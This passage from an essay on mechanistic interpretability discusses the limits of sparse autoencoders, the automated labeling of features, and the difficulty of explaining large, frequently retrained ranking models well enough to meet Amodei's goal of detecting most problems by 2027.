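In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, is also optimistic, and has a commercial interest in the field's success. Lee Sharkey and colleagues were more cautious in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published the same year. *Latent Terms* cites their work when it says that sparse autoencoders have limits researchers haven't overcome. Its own examples are that an autoencoder may miss some of a network's concepts, and that the features it finds may depend on its training text.

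Both limits matter when engineers want to rule out a fault. They can test a feature that promotes spam if they find one, but if they don't, the ranker may still promote spam through a combination that the autoencoder missed. To know whether they have reached Amodei's goal of detecting most problems, researchers would need a way to count the problems they missed. They can do this partly by planting faults in a network and seeing how many a tool detects, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

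Nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers now have language models write the labels and other models check them by predicting when each feature will be active. Barez and colleagues warn that a labeling model can make the same mistake on every feature, and suggest that people check a random sample of the labels, for example 5%. For the 32,768 features in *Latent Terms*, that would be about 1,640 labels, and engineers might have to repeat the work after each retraining.

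The rankers that researchers have explained best are small and fairly old. TAS-B dates from 2021, and the film recommender had three layers. Companies are moving to language models with billions of weights, and Moma's engineers were already releasing a new ranker every day in 2021. If explaining a ranker takes months, the company may have replaced it by the time the research is finished.
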